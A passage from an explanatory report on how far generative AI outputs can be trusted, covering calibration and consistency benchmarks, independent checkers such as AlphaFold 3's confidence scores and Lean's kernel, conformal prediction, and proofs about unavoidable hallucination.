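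| Method of estimating uncertainty | Calibration error, 1.7B → 4B | Ranking score, 1.7B → 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 8.8 → 8.2 | 80.6 → 86.2 |
| EigV | 13.4 → 13.1 | 84.4 → 88.2 |
| NumSet | 34.7 → 30.8 | 84.6 → 87.8 |
| BSDetector | 23.1 → 29.0 | 65.5 → 77.3 |

Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and the share of answers that were right. It hardly changed for two methods, fell for NumSet and rose for BSDetector. The ranking score is the chance, in per cent, that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, and it improved for all four methods. Better ranking could help a doctor who has time to check only the most doubtful summaries.

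In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are LLMs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models. Confidence ratings had also generally become better at separating successes from failures on customer-service tasks, but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So a buyer can't assume that a more capable model gives better warnings of its errors, and has to measure this on the work in question.

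Developers also test for factual errors and publish the results in system cards, their safety reports on new models. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) cover performance in cases that users had flagged. Such cases are a hard test and useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often a hospital will encounter errors. Flagged conversations contain more problems than ordinary ones, which makes a model look worse than it usually is. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed, such as a convincing but false citation that no one looked up, and in medicine those may be the most dangerous. To get a usable error rate, the hospital has to check a random sample of the model's output in its own work.

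### Right once and right every time

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then at least one of k attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and all of them are right with probability pᵏ. When p is 0.9 and k is 4, these probabilities are 99.99% and 66%. A hospital that will use whatever answer the model gives needs a high probability that every attempt is right.

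*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they succeeded on every family of questions, so they had the necessary ability. When their answers had to stay correct across repeated runs and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. For one of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding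 consistently was 80 percentage points.

Some of the fall from 97% to 86% is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure is still a useful corrective, because a reader who saw only the 97% might think the problem was solved. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, which is a concern for anyone who wants a model to read scans or gauges.

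These percentages do not apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues sampled known weak spots. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, had got it wrong at least once in four tries. People also miss some easy-looking questions. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 common-sense and trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's makers used to say that this average beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that claim.

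Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on longer tasks. They took 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. From τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, they used 26 airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. If p is now the share of the five runs that succeeded, the consistency of a task is

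(2p − 1)²,

which they averaged over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

Consistency was low in every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Many models also did worse when the instructions were simply reworded. Over 24 months, a combined score for consistency, robustness and confidence rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

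The consistency formula makes the flat trend look somewhat worse than it is, because a model that fails all five attempts at a task also scores 1. If a new model succeeds four times in five where its predecessor always failed, consistency drops from 1 to 0.36, even though the new model is better. The trend may therefore be flat partly because newer models have begun to succeed at tasks that earlier ones failed. Recent models also broke the airline's rules much less often, and their most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors.

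Tests can also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found faults in them, including incorrect answer keys. With those tasks included, the agents had seemed more overconfident, because some confident, correct answers were marked wrong.

Asking a model again does not help when it makes the same mistake every time. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 questions about images, and all eight got 461 of the questions (16%) wrong on every run. It added GPT-6 Astra to the comparison only later. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that call for visual intuition. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of those failures had the same cause, such as missing a decisive detail.

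Shared errors are in one way easier to manage than random ones, because testers can find them in advance and a hospital can avoid using the model for tasks where they occur. But semantic entropy does not detect them, since it is zero when a model repeats the same mistake, and they make a second opinion from another model less useful.

### From the test to a new setting

The most serious objection to trust based on results is that an average describes only the cases that went into it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge can all change which agent ranks highest and whether a buyer uses it. A model that is right on 99% of routine patients and 80% of complicated ones would score 98% at a local hospital where 5% of patients are complicated, but just under 90% at a specialist centre where half are.

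If the testers publish separate accuracy figures for each group, the specialist centre can work out the model's average accuracy for its own mix of patients before it buys. This estimate holds only if accuracy within each group is the same at the centre as at the first hospital. It won't be if the model learned to recognise the first hospital's portable X-ray machine, or if the centre treats kinds of patients the testers never saw.

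Real questions are also less complete than test questions, so the missing information that lowers Majumdar's ceiling may not show up in a test. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose measuring how much a clarification C would reduce a model's uncertainty:

I = H(Y | x) − average of H(Y | x, C),

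where H(Y | x) is the model's uncertainty about its answer Y to the question x. Suppose a model wavers evenly between two doses for a child, an uncertainty of one bit. If it settles on one dose once it knows the child's weight, the missing weight accounted for the whole bit, and the model should have asked for it. If it still wavers, asking was no use and it should refer the case to a person. A test that gives the weight in every question cannot show whether the model would have asked.

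Defenders of measured trust reply that testing should continue after a hospital buys a model. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects for years after approving a drug, and a hospital can review a random sample of a model's output each week. If a change in the patients or the model leads to more errors, the error rate in the samples will eventually rise.

Monitoring can take a long time to detect a problem. If the rate of serious errors doubles from 1% to 2%, the hospital must review roughly 900 summaries to have about a four-in-five chance of noticing, with little risk of a false alarm. If it reviews one in ten, it will have issued 9,000 by then, and about 160 summaries with serious errors will have gone out unreviewed. Monitoring therefore protects future patients much better than present ones. Detection is even slower when errors take years to come to light, as with a missed cancer.

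Models also change faster than drugs. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1899, but one model version's performance record may not hold for its successor. A hospital can keep the old version, if the developer still offers it, and miss the improvements, or it can switch and repeat at least some of the tests.

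Rabanser and colleagues propose requiring more evidence for agents that act with more freedom. If an agent completes nine tasks in ten and nobody can predict which ones it will get wrong, it may still help a person who reviews its work, but letting it act without that review could be unacceptable. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a supervised pilot into full use. A hospital could start by having doctors review every summary, which would protect patients and measure the error rate on its own wards, and then relax the review if the rate stayed low. The measured rate would be accurate only if the doctors kept reviewing carefully, and their attention may slip after the first few hundred summaries without a mistake.

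## The case for pairing a generative model with an independent check

When a hospital's doctors review every summary a generative model writes, the doctors and the model together can be much more reliable than the model alone. People who favour this arrangement accept that generative models will keep making errors, and they want a second step that stops the errors before anyone acts on them.

### How much a check removes

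Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. A checker that misses 2% of the wrong ones lets 10 through, which is 0.1% of all outputs. A checker that misses 40% lets 200 through, or 2%. In general, the share of outputs that are wrong and still pass is

e × m,

where e is the generator's error rate and m is the probability that the checker passes an output that is wrong.

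The checker's miss rate, m, depends on which errors it is checking for. A checker might miss only 2% of the errors that testers plant at random but 40% of the generator's own errors, because it learned from the same data and has the same blind spots.

Even a good checker can approve mostly wrong answers if nearly everything it receives is wrong. Suppose a model proposes 10,000 catalysts and only 100 of them work. A checker that misses 2% of the failures passes 198 of them, so even if it also passes all 100 good ones, about two thirds of the approved catalysts are useless. A laboratory can tolerate that failure rate because it will test the catalysts anyway, but a clinic could not accept it for treatments.

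Asking whether an output looks right is the weakest check, because a generative model learns to produce things that look right. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI breaks the link between looking convincing and being true, and cites an experiment in which blinded reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. A program built to detect AI text identified the generated abstracts with high accuracy. The paper also gives the example of a diffusion model that reconstructs what a person saw from their brain activity. The picture can be photorealistic even when the brain data contributed almost nothing.

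### Rathkopf's account of hallucination in science

In *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026), the philosopher Charles Rathkopf asks how scientists can gain knowledge from models that will always hallucinate. He gives two reasons why they always will. First, there are too many possible outputs for any data set to show which are real. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Second, real examples tend to lie in separate, thin regions of the space of possible outputs. A model that moves smoothly between these regions will sometimes produce something from the gap, such as a hand with impossible anatomy.

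Rathkopf defines a hallucination as an output that misrepresents its subject when people interpret it in the usual way, where the misrepresentation serves no purpose and comes from the model's own generation. A physicist's deliberate simplification therefore does not count, nor does a mistake that the model copied from a mislabelled training example. Whether an output misrepresents its subject depends on how people interpret it. An artificial picture of a cat misleads someone who takes it for a photograph of a particular animal, but not someone who knows where it came from and only wants to see what cats look like.

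This definition measures outputs against the world rather than the training data. Sumukh Aithal and colleagues had proposed a different test, which counts an output as a hallucination if it falls where real data are very rare. On artificial data sets, their filter removed 95% of hallucinations. Rathkopf objects that a scientific discovery may also fall where data are rare, so the filter could discard the most valuable outputs along with the errors.

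His main example is AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), its developers, Abramson, Adler and colleagues, call hallucination the biggest issue with the diffusion approach. Many proteins contain disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape, and the model may invent a plausible structure for them. The developers reduced this danger by changing the training and by attaching a confidence score to each part of the output.

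The change in training drew on what biologists already knew about disorder. The developers added structures predicted by an earlier program, AlphaFold-Multimer, in which disordered stretches usually appear as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 learned to draw such loops itself and hallucinated far less. In an earlier version of his paper, Rathkopf gave physics more of the credit, arguing that training penalties for overlapping atoms and impossible bond lengths rest on evidence largely independent of the training data. But Abramson and colleagues report that they left these penalties, which AlphaFold 2 had needed, out of AlphaFold 3. So theory guides AlphaFold 3's training less than that version suggested, and mainly through the choice of examples, which include structures that scientists worked out with X-rays and other physical methods.

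The confidence score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. During training, the developers had the model generate complete structures, compared them with the experimental ones, and trained an extra part of the network to predict the size of the differences. Researchers generally treat a score above 70 as high and one above 90 as very high. The program also generates several candidates, 25 in most of the developers' tests, and ranks them by confidence, penalizing faults such as overlapping atoms.

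Abramson and colleagues tested the confidence scores on 8,856 molecular complexes published after the training data ended, and found that they tracked accuracy well. Hallucinated regions typically received very low scores, so a biologist who sees a neat spiral with a score of 40 knows not to rely on it. Rathkopf therefore thinks the danger can be neutralised, because the model still hallucinates but the error does not reach the scientist's conclusion. He says we should judge the reliability of the whole workflow, including the scores and the people who know how to read them. His second example is SEEDS, a diffusion model that generates weather ensembles. Forecasters know that each ensemble member is only one possibility, so they don't act on it as if it were the forecast.

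Ramón Alvarado, another philosopher, has argued that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, which the opacity of neural networks generally prevents. Rathkopf replies that scientists need only know the conditions in which errors occur and understand the subject well enough to filter them out. That seems right, but as he acknowledges, people can build such a workflow only where they already have mature knowledge of the subject. Biologists knew about disordered proteins before AlphaFold 3 generated false structures for them. A doctor who asks an LLM about a poorly understood disease may have no comparable knowledge to check the answer against.

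### When the checker shares the blind spots

AlphaFold 3's confidence score is not a fully independent check, because it comes from the same network and training data as the predicted structure. Rathkopf considered this worry in the earlier version and answered that the scores only need to agree with actual accuracy across a wide range of cases. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested cases outside that range in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025).

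Masters and colleagues studied AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a smaller molecule that binds to it. One test used CDK2, a protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP and asked each program to predict the structure again. For comparison, they ran physical simulations that estimate how often the ATP would stay in the pocket.

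| Change to the pocket | ATP stays, in simulation | What the four programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Replace all 11 with glycine, which removes their side chains | 42% | ATP in the same pose, with small shifts |
| Replace all 11 with phenylalanine, which fills the pocket | 0% | ATP in or biased towards the pocket, wholly inside it in two programs |
| Replace each with a dissimilar amino acid | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

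Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The other two tests are strong evidence, but the glycine test is weaker because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay in the pocket anyway. Three of the four programs also kept a drug-like molecule in the disrupted pocket of a second protein, MEK1, whose structure was not in their training data.

Masters and colleagues then repeated the three kinds of change on a standard set of 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the program placed the binding molecule correctly in 78% of the intact proteins. With the pocket wrecked, it still put the molecule in the same place in 42% to 52% of cases. The share of unchanged placements hardly depended on the confidence score, so a user could not have used the score to spot the problem.

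The likely cause is that the programs look up related proteins before they predict, and a protein with 11 changes still has the same relatives. Nobody designs drugs for proteins this badly damaged, and the programs did respond to some other changes. For example, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved a sugar out of its pocket as the researchers blocked the groups that held it there. But a virus or a tumour can become resistant to a drug through a small change in the pocket, and a program that relies on related proteins may miss it.

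This weakness is more serious when researchers use such programs to judge other models' output. Protein designers often generate a new protein with one network and use a structure predictor to assess whether it will work. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) warns that scores from these predictors often rank failed designs highly. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of current programs depends strongly on how closely a case resembles their training data. In some of the failures, the program generated the correct position, but the ranking step selected another candidate.

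The simulations in the CDK2 test were a better check because they calculate forces between atoms, so they do not share the networks' tendency to copy from related proteins. They predicted that ATP had no chance of staying in the filled pocket. Masters and colleagues recommend following up important predictions with simulations or experiments, and also suggest quick tests such as counting overlapping atoms. A quick test would catch some of AlphaFold 3's remaining errors. In one benchmark, 4.4% of its predictions contained a part that was the mirror image of the right one, even though the ranking penalised this. But a structure can pass every quick test and still show a drug in a pocket that would repel it.

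### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's output without requiring any knowledge of how the model works. It turns a single prediction into a range or a list that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days patients will stay, and wants ranges that are right 80% of the time. It takes nine past patients whom the model did not train on and calculates how far off each prediction was. In order of size, the errors are

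0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.5 days.

With n past cases and a permitted failure rate α, the rule is to take the error in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 2.0 days. If the model predicts six days for the next patient, the hospital reports a range of four to eight days.

If the new patient is like the other nine, the new error is equally likely to take any place when the ten errors are ranked by size. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 2.0 days. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model makes large errors on the past cases, so the ranges become wide. The same method can turn a model's scores for possible diagnoses into a list that includes the right one 80% of the time, though the list for a difficult patient may be too long to help.

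The guarantee holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. It also holds only on average. With nine past patients, the true success rate of the hospital's ranges could easily be 70% or 90%, depending on which nine it used. Using several hundred patients would mostly fix this problem, but the success rate could still differ between groups of patients. Suppose the ranges are right 85% of the time for the 90% of patients who are routine, but only 35% of the time for the 10% who are complicated. The overall rate is still the promised 80%, but the ranges are wrong for most of the complicated patients, who most need good predictions.

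Even the average success rate does not hold under distribution shift. If a specialist centre where half the patients are complicated uses the hospital's ranges, the ranges will be right only 60% of the time, and nothing in the output will show this. The centre can fix the problem by repeating the calculation on its own patients, giving complicated patients more weight if it knows the new mix, or calculating separate ranges for each group. All three remedies require someone to notice the shift and to have recent cases with known outcomes.

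### Confidence regions for rare cases

A guarantee that holds only on average is not enough for scientists who study rare objects. Astronomers, for example, use generative models to infer the cause of a measurement. When a high-energy gamma ray hits the atmosphere, it sets off a shower of particles, and the model estimates the ray's energy and direction from the particles that reach the ground. It outputs a posterior, π(θ | x), which gives the probability of each possible cause θ given the data x. Astronomers usually report the smallest region that contains 90% of this probability.

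The posterior is biased towards values that were common in training. If most training showers came from low-energy rays, the model will tend to underestimate the energy of a rare high-energy ray, and the 90% region may well exclude the true value.

*Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) presents a correction called the Frequentist-Bayes protocol, or FreB. It uses a separate set of calibration examples with known causes. For every candidate cause θ, these examples show what posterior density the model usually gives to θ when θ is the true cause. FreB then calculates

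p(θ) = the probability that data truly caused by θ would give θ a density as low as the observed one, or lower,

and keeps every θ for which p(θ) is above 0.1. The true cause survives this test 90% of the time, whatever it is.

When a ray has an energy of 8.4 TeV, which was rare in the training data, the model gives that energy a low density, so an ordinary 90% region leaves it out. The calibration examples show that the model gives 8.4 TeV a low density even for rays that have that energy. The low density is therefore no evidence against 8.4 TeV, and FreB keeps it in the region.

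The first test of FreB used simulated showers. The researchers trained a model on rays typical of the Crab Nebula and measured how often its 90% regions contained the true values. They did so 86% of the time for rays from the Crab Nebula, 81% for rays from the galaxy Markarian 421, and 73% for rays that dark matter might produce. FreB raised the rate to 90% for all three. In a second simulated test, two models with different assumptions about the Milky Way gave conflicting estimates for the same star, and neither model's 90% regions ever contained its true properties. With FreB, both models' regions contained them about 90% of the time.

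The third test used real stars. A model that had learned mostly from giant stars had almost no chance of giving a correct region for a star like the Sun. After the researchers applied FreB with labelled examples of the missing kinds, the regions were correct 90% of the time, but they were larger. The researchers had created the gap by withholding data, so they knew the right examples existed. Even a model trained on a representative sample was right only on average. Its regions for underrepresented stars were too small, the same weakness as in the hospital example.

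FreB still works when some causes become more or less common, but not when the way causes produce data changes. It suits astronomy because gamma rays of the same energy make the same kind of shower whichever source they come from. In medicine, a new scanner can make the same tumour look different, and the hospital would then need calibration scans from that machine. The method also applies to a handful of numbers, such as an energy and two angles, and has no obvious counterpart for a three-page discharge summary.

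### What a proof checker certifies

The generator-and-checker approach has succeeded most clearly in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof as code. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in the talk *Lean* that a small program called the kernel makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. Users can also export a proof and have other programs check it.

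The kernel applies fixed rules to each step. It did not learn these rules from the LLM's training text, so persuasive arguments don't affect it, and its miss rate m is close to zero however bad the generator is. Formal proof also changes how mathematicians collaborate. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), no researcher can personally check every result they need, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can build on a result wherever it appeared.

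On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof among mathematicians. That leaves roughly 400 papers for people to check. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, while a human referee can spend months on a difficult paper. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because they contained errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and longer checking may find more.

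A checked proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a carelessly stated theorem about fractions may be true for a reason unrelated to the original question. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, although that usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

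The same division of labour is possible in software. de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof guarantees only what the specification states. If the specification requires only that unpacking a file restores the original, a program too slow to be useful could still satisfy it.

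A diagnosis can't be proved the way a theorem can, because no set of accepted premises implies it. The same cough, fever and shadow on an X-ray can come from pneumonia or a tumour, and sound reasoning from the notes can still lead to a wrong diagnosis if a nurse recorded the wrong patient's temperature. A program can check some parts of the output against explicit rules, such as whether a dose exceeds the limit for a child's weight. Hospitals mostly rely on clinicians to check the rest, much as materials scientists rely on making the compound and power engineers rely on backup controllers. These checks can be good, but each misses some errors, and someone has to measure how often.

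A program could prove that an evacuation plan gets 60,000 people out of a town within six hours, given a map, the capacity of each road and an assumed number of cars. This check would be useful because it would catch a plan that sends everyone over the same bridge. But it would not show whether the bridge will still be standing, whether the floodwater will come from the expected direction, or whether parents will first drive the other way to collect their children from school. Planners can test some of these assumptions against past floods and rehearsals, but that evidence will be statistical, like the evidence for the model that wrote the plan.

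## What the proofs about unavoidable error establish

Independent checks would matter less if developers could stop a model from making errors in the first place. Several researchers have tried to prove that this is impossible. Few people dispute the mathematics, but each proof has its own definition of error, and some of those definitions have little to do with the mistakes a model might make in, for example, a discharge summary.

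### A truth that defeats every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) asked in *Hallucination is Inevitable* whether any amount of training could eliminate hallucination in an LLM. Nobody has a formal definition of truth for ordinary language, so they represented the world as a function f that gives one correct answer to every possible question. They treated any program that always stops and gives an answer as an LLM, and let it learn from any number of correct examples. By their definition, an LLM hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

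Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of training and a column for every possible question. A corner of it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
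| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| The truth, f | no | no | yes |

Xu and colleagues construct f by going down the diagonal of the table and reversing each answer. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, so no model in the table matches f on every question. If longer answers are possible, f can also differ on question n from all of the first n models, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

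The same argument works for a single LLM, since a table can have one model in it. So every LLM gets something wrong that a computer could calculate correctly. No LLM can therefore remove all its own hallucinations by checking its work or reasoning for longer.

The weakness of the result is that f is constructed only to contradict the models and has no connection to medicine or engineering. If a hospital wants the maximum dose of each of the 2,000 drugs it stocks, a program can store the 2,000 correct answers and never get one wrong. The theorem still applies to that program, but the errors it guarantees are all on other questions. The theorem also applies to a pocket calculator and to Lenat's rule-based Cyc, so it gives no reason to prefer one architecture to another.

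Xu and colleagues also list more concrete problems that require too much computation for LLMs to solve. One is to write out every string of n letters using only a and b, which for n = 30 means more than a billion strings. Some of the others are hard only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. Running out of time on such a problem is different from how ChatGPT failed the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within an LLM's abilities, which are the errors a hospital mostly worries about.

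The theorem does not apply to models that refuse to answer or models that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database. The paper still concludes that nobody should let an LLM make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids. That may be good advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, which gives no probability of error for any decision.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

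An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose a machine picks a whole number at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the machine picks one of them only about once in a million tries.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that a single ground truth can make every possible program err infinitely often. But they measure error by how often users encounter it. With enough correct training data drawn from the same distribution as users' questions, developers can make the probability of a hallucination as small as they like.

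The proof relies on a deliberately simple algorithm called the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question and answer in the training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data nearly every question a user asks is already stored. The infinitely many questions that concern Xu and colleagues still exist, but users rarely ask them.

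The guarantee requires an enormous amount of training data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the guarantee for questions of that length requires more training examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case unless its designers assume something about the structure of language or of the task. They argue that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the failure. They don't propose their result as a method for building LLMs.

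The proof applies only if every training answer is acceptable and the questions in use resemble those in training. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere can't count on either condition, so the favorable result may not hold there.

### From writing a text to judging it

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala instead asked which errors a model will make because it learned to imitate text. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, they define a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, so a new and correct theorem would count as a hallucination.

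A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), accounts for users' prompts and for answers such as "I don't know". *Nature* published it online in April 2026 and in print in May. The paper divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, so any errors the theory predicts have a source other than bad data.

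Kalai and colleagues then turn the LLM into a classifier that answers the question "Is this text valid?" It accepts a text if the LLM would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test it on a mixture in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Their theorem is

error rate of the LLM ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ.

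The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the LLM writes the texts the classifier accepts and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof has one case for each mistake a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts a false text, the LLM writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the LLM's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the LLM has given that text a low probability. A calibrated LLM must write low-probability texts about as often as they occur in training, and because few of the texts available are valid, most of the ones it writes are false.

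Suppose an LLM has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. The classifier is therefore wrong on the valid half of the test and right on the other half, which gives it an error rate of 0.5. By the theorem, the LLM's error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate when it picks a date at random is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

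The theorem predicts few errors where valid and false texts are easy to tell apart, as with spelling. It does not depend on next-word prediction or the transformer architecture. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extend it to models that reason or search before they answer, though a search helps with the birthday only if some document records it.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often an LLM will lack a fact by using a method Alan Turing devised to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a small collection of documents contains ten mentions of birthdays: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each in obituaries. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, concern a person who appears only once. Turing's method uses this share to estimate the chance that the next mention will concern someone new.

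If a question is about someone whose birthday isn't in the training data, the LLM can only guess, and with 365 dates to choose from it will nearly always be wrong. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how often such questions will come up. So if 20% appear exactly once, the LLM should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors fall on the birthdays it never saw, not on those that appeared once, which it may have memorised.

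The full bound subtracts some corrections from the 20%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training facts that appear once, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays |E| is 364. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the corrections take off about one percentage point, leaving 19%. With a million they take off about 12 points, so the guarantee drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to s, so the bound can't be much higher. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between once-mentioned facts and hallucination.

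The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so knowing some doesn't help predict the others. Many medical facts are related, so a model that wasn't trained on a particular combination of drugs may still work out that it is dangerous because both drugs slow the heart. A patient's allergies are closer to birthdays, and no model should guess a patient's allergies. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in training. Doctors at a clinic for rare diseases would ask about obscure facts much more often than those facts appear in training, so the error rate could be higher there.

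Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every hallucination. Published articles usually appear in many reference lists, but LLMs have been notorious for inventing citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be a poor fit for this task, and that a database of titles would be more reliable. Their example of a poor fit is the trigram model, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She was completely out of" or "He was completely out of", such a model can't use the pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun is too far back. If "she" and "he" are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Better architectures have solved this particular problem.

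### How "I don't know" escapes the bound

An LLM that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The theorem allows for this through δ. If the training data always give a date and the LLM never does, δ is 1, and the bound falls below zero.

The bound therefore applies to models that stay calibrated after pretraining. Pretraining drives δ towards zero, because a model that wrote its favoured texts too often or too rarely could lower its loss by rescaling their probabilities. Developers can undo this calibration in post-training by teaching the model to decline when it lacks a fact. Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text isn't enough, because a calibrated model learns to abstain only about as often as the people who wrote the text. For example, people who write obituaries usually know the birthday and state it, so the model learns to state one even when it hasn't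 learned the correct date.

A doctor cares about a different kind of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An LLM that says "I don't know" whenever its best guess has less than a 75% chance of being right no longer imitates its training text, so it loses the first kind of calibration, but its stated confidence can still be accurate. The theorem therefore does not show that a model with trustworthy confidence scores must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. They still think accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer.

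### Scoring wrong answers below no answer

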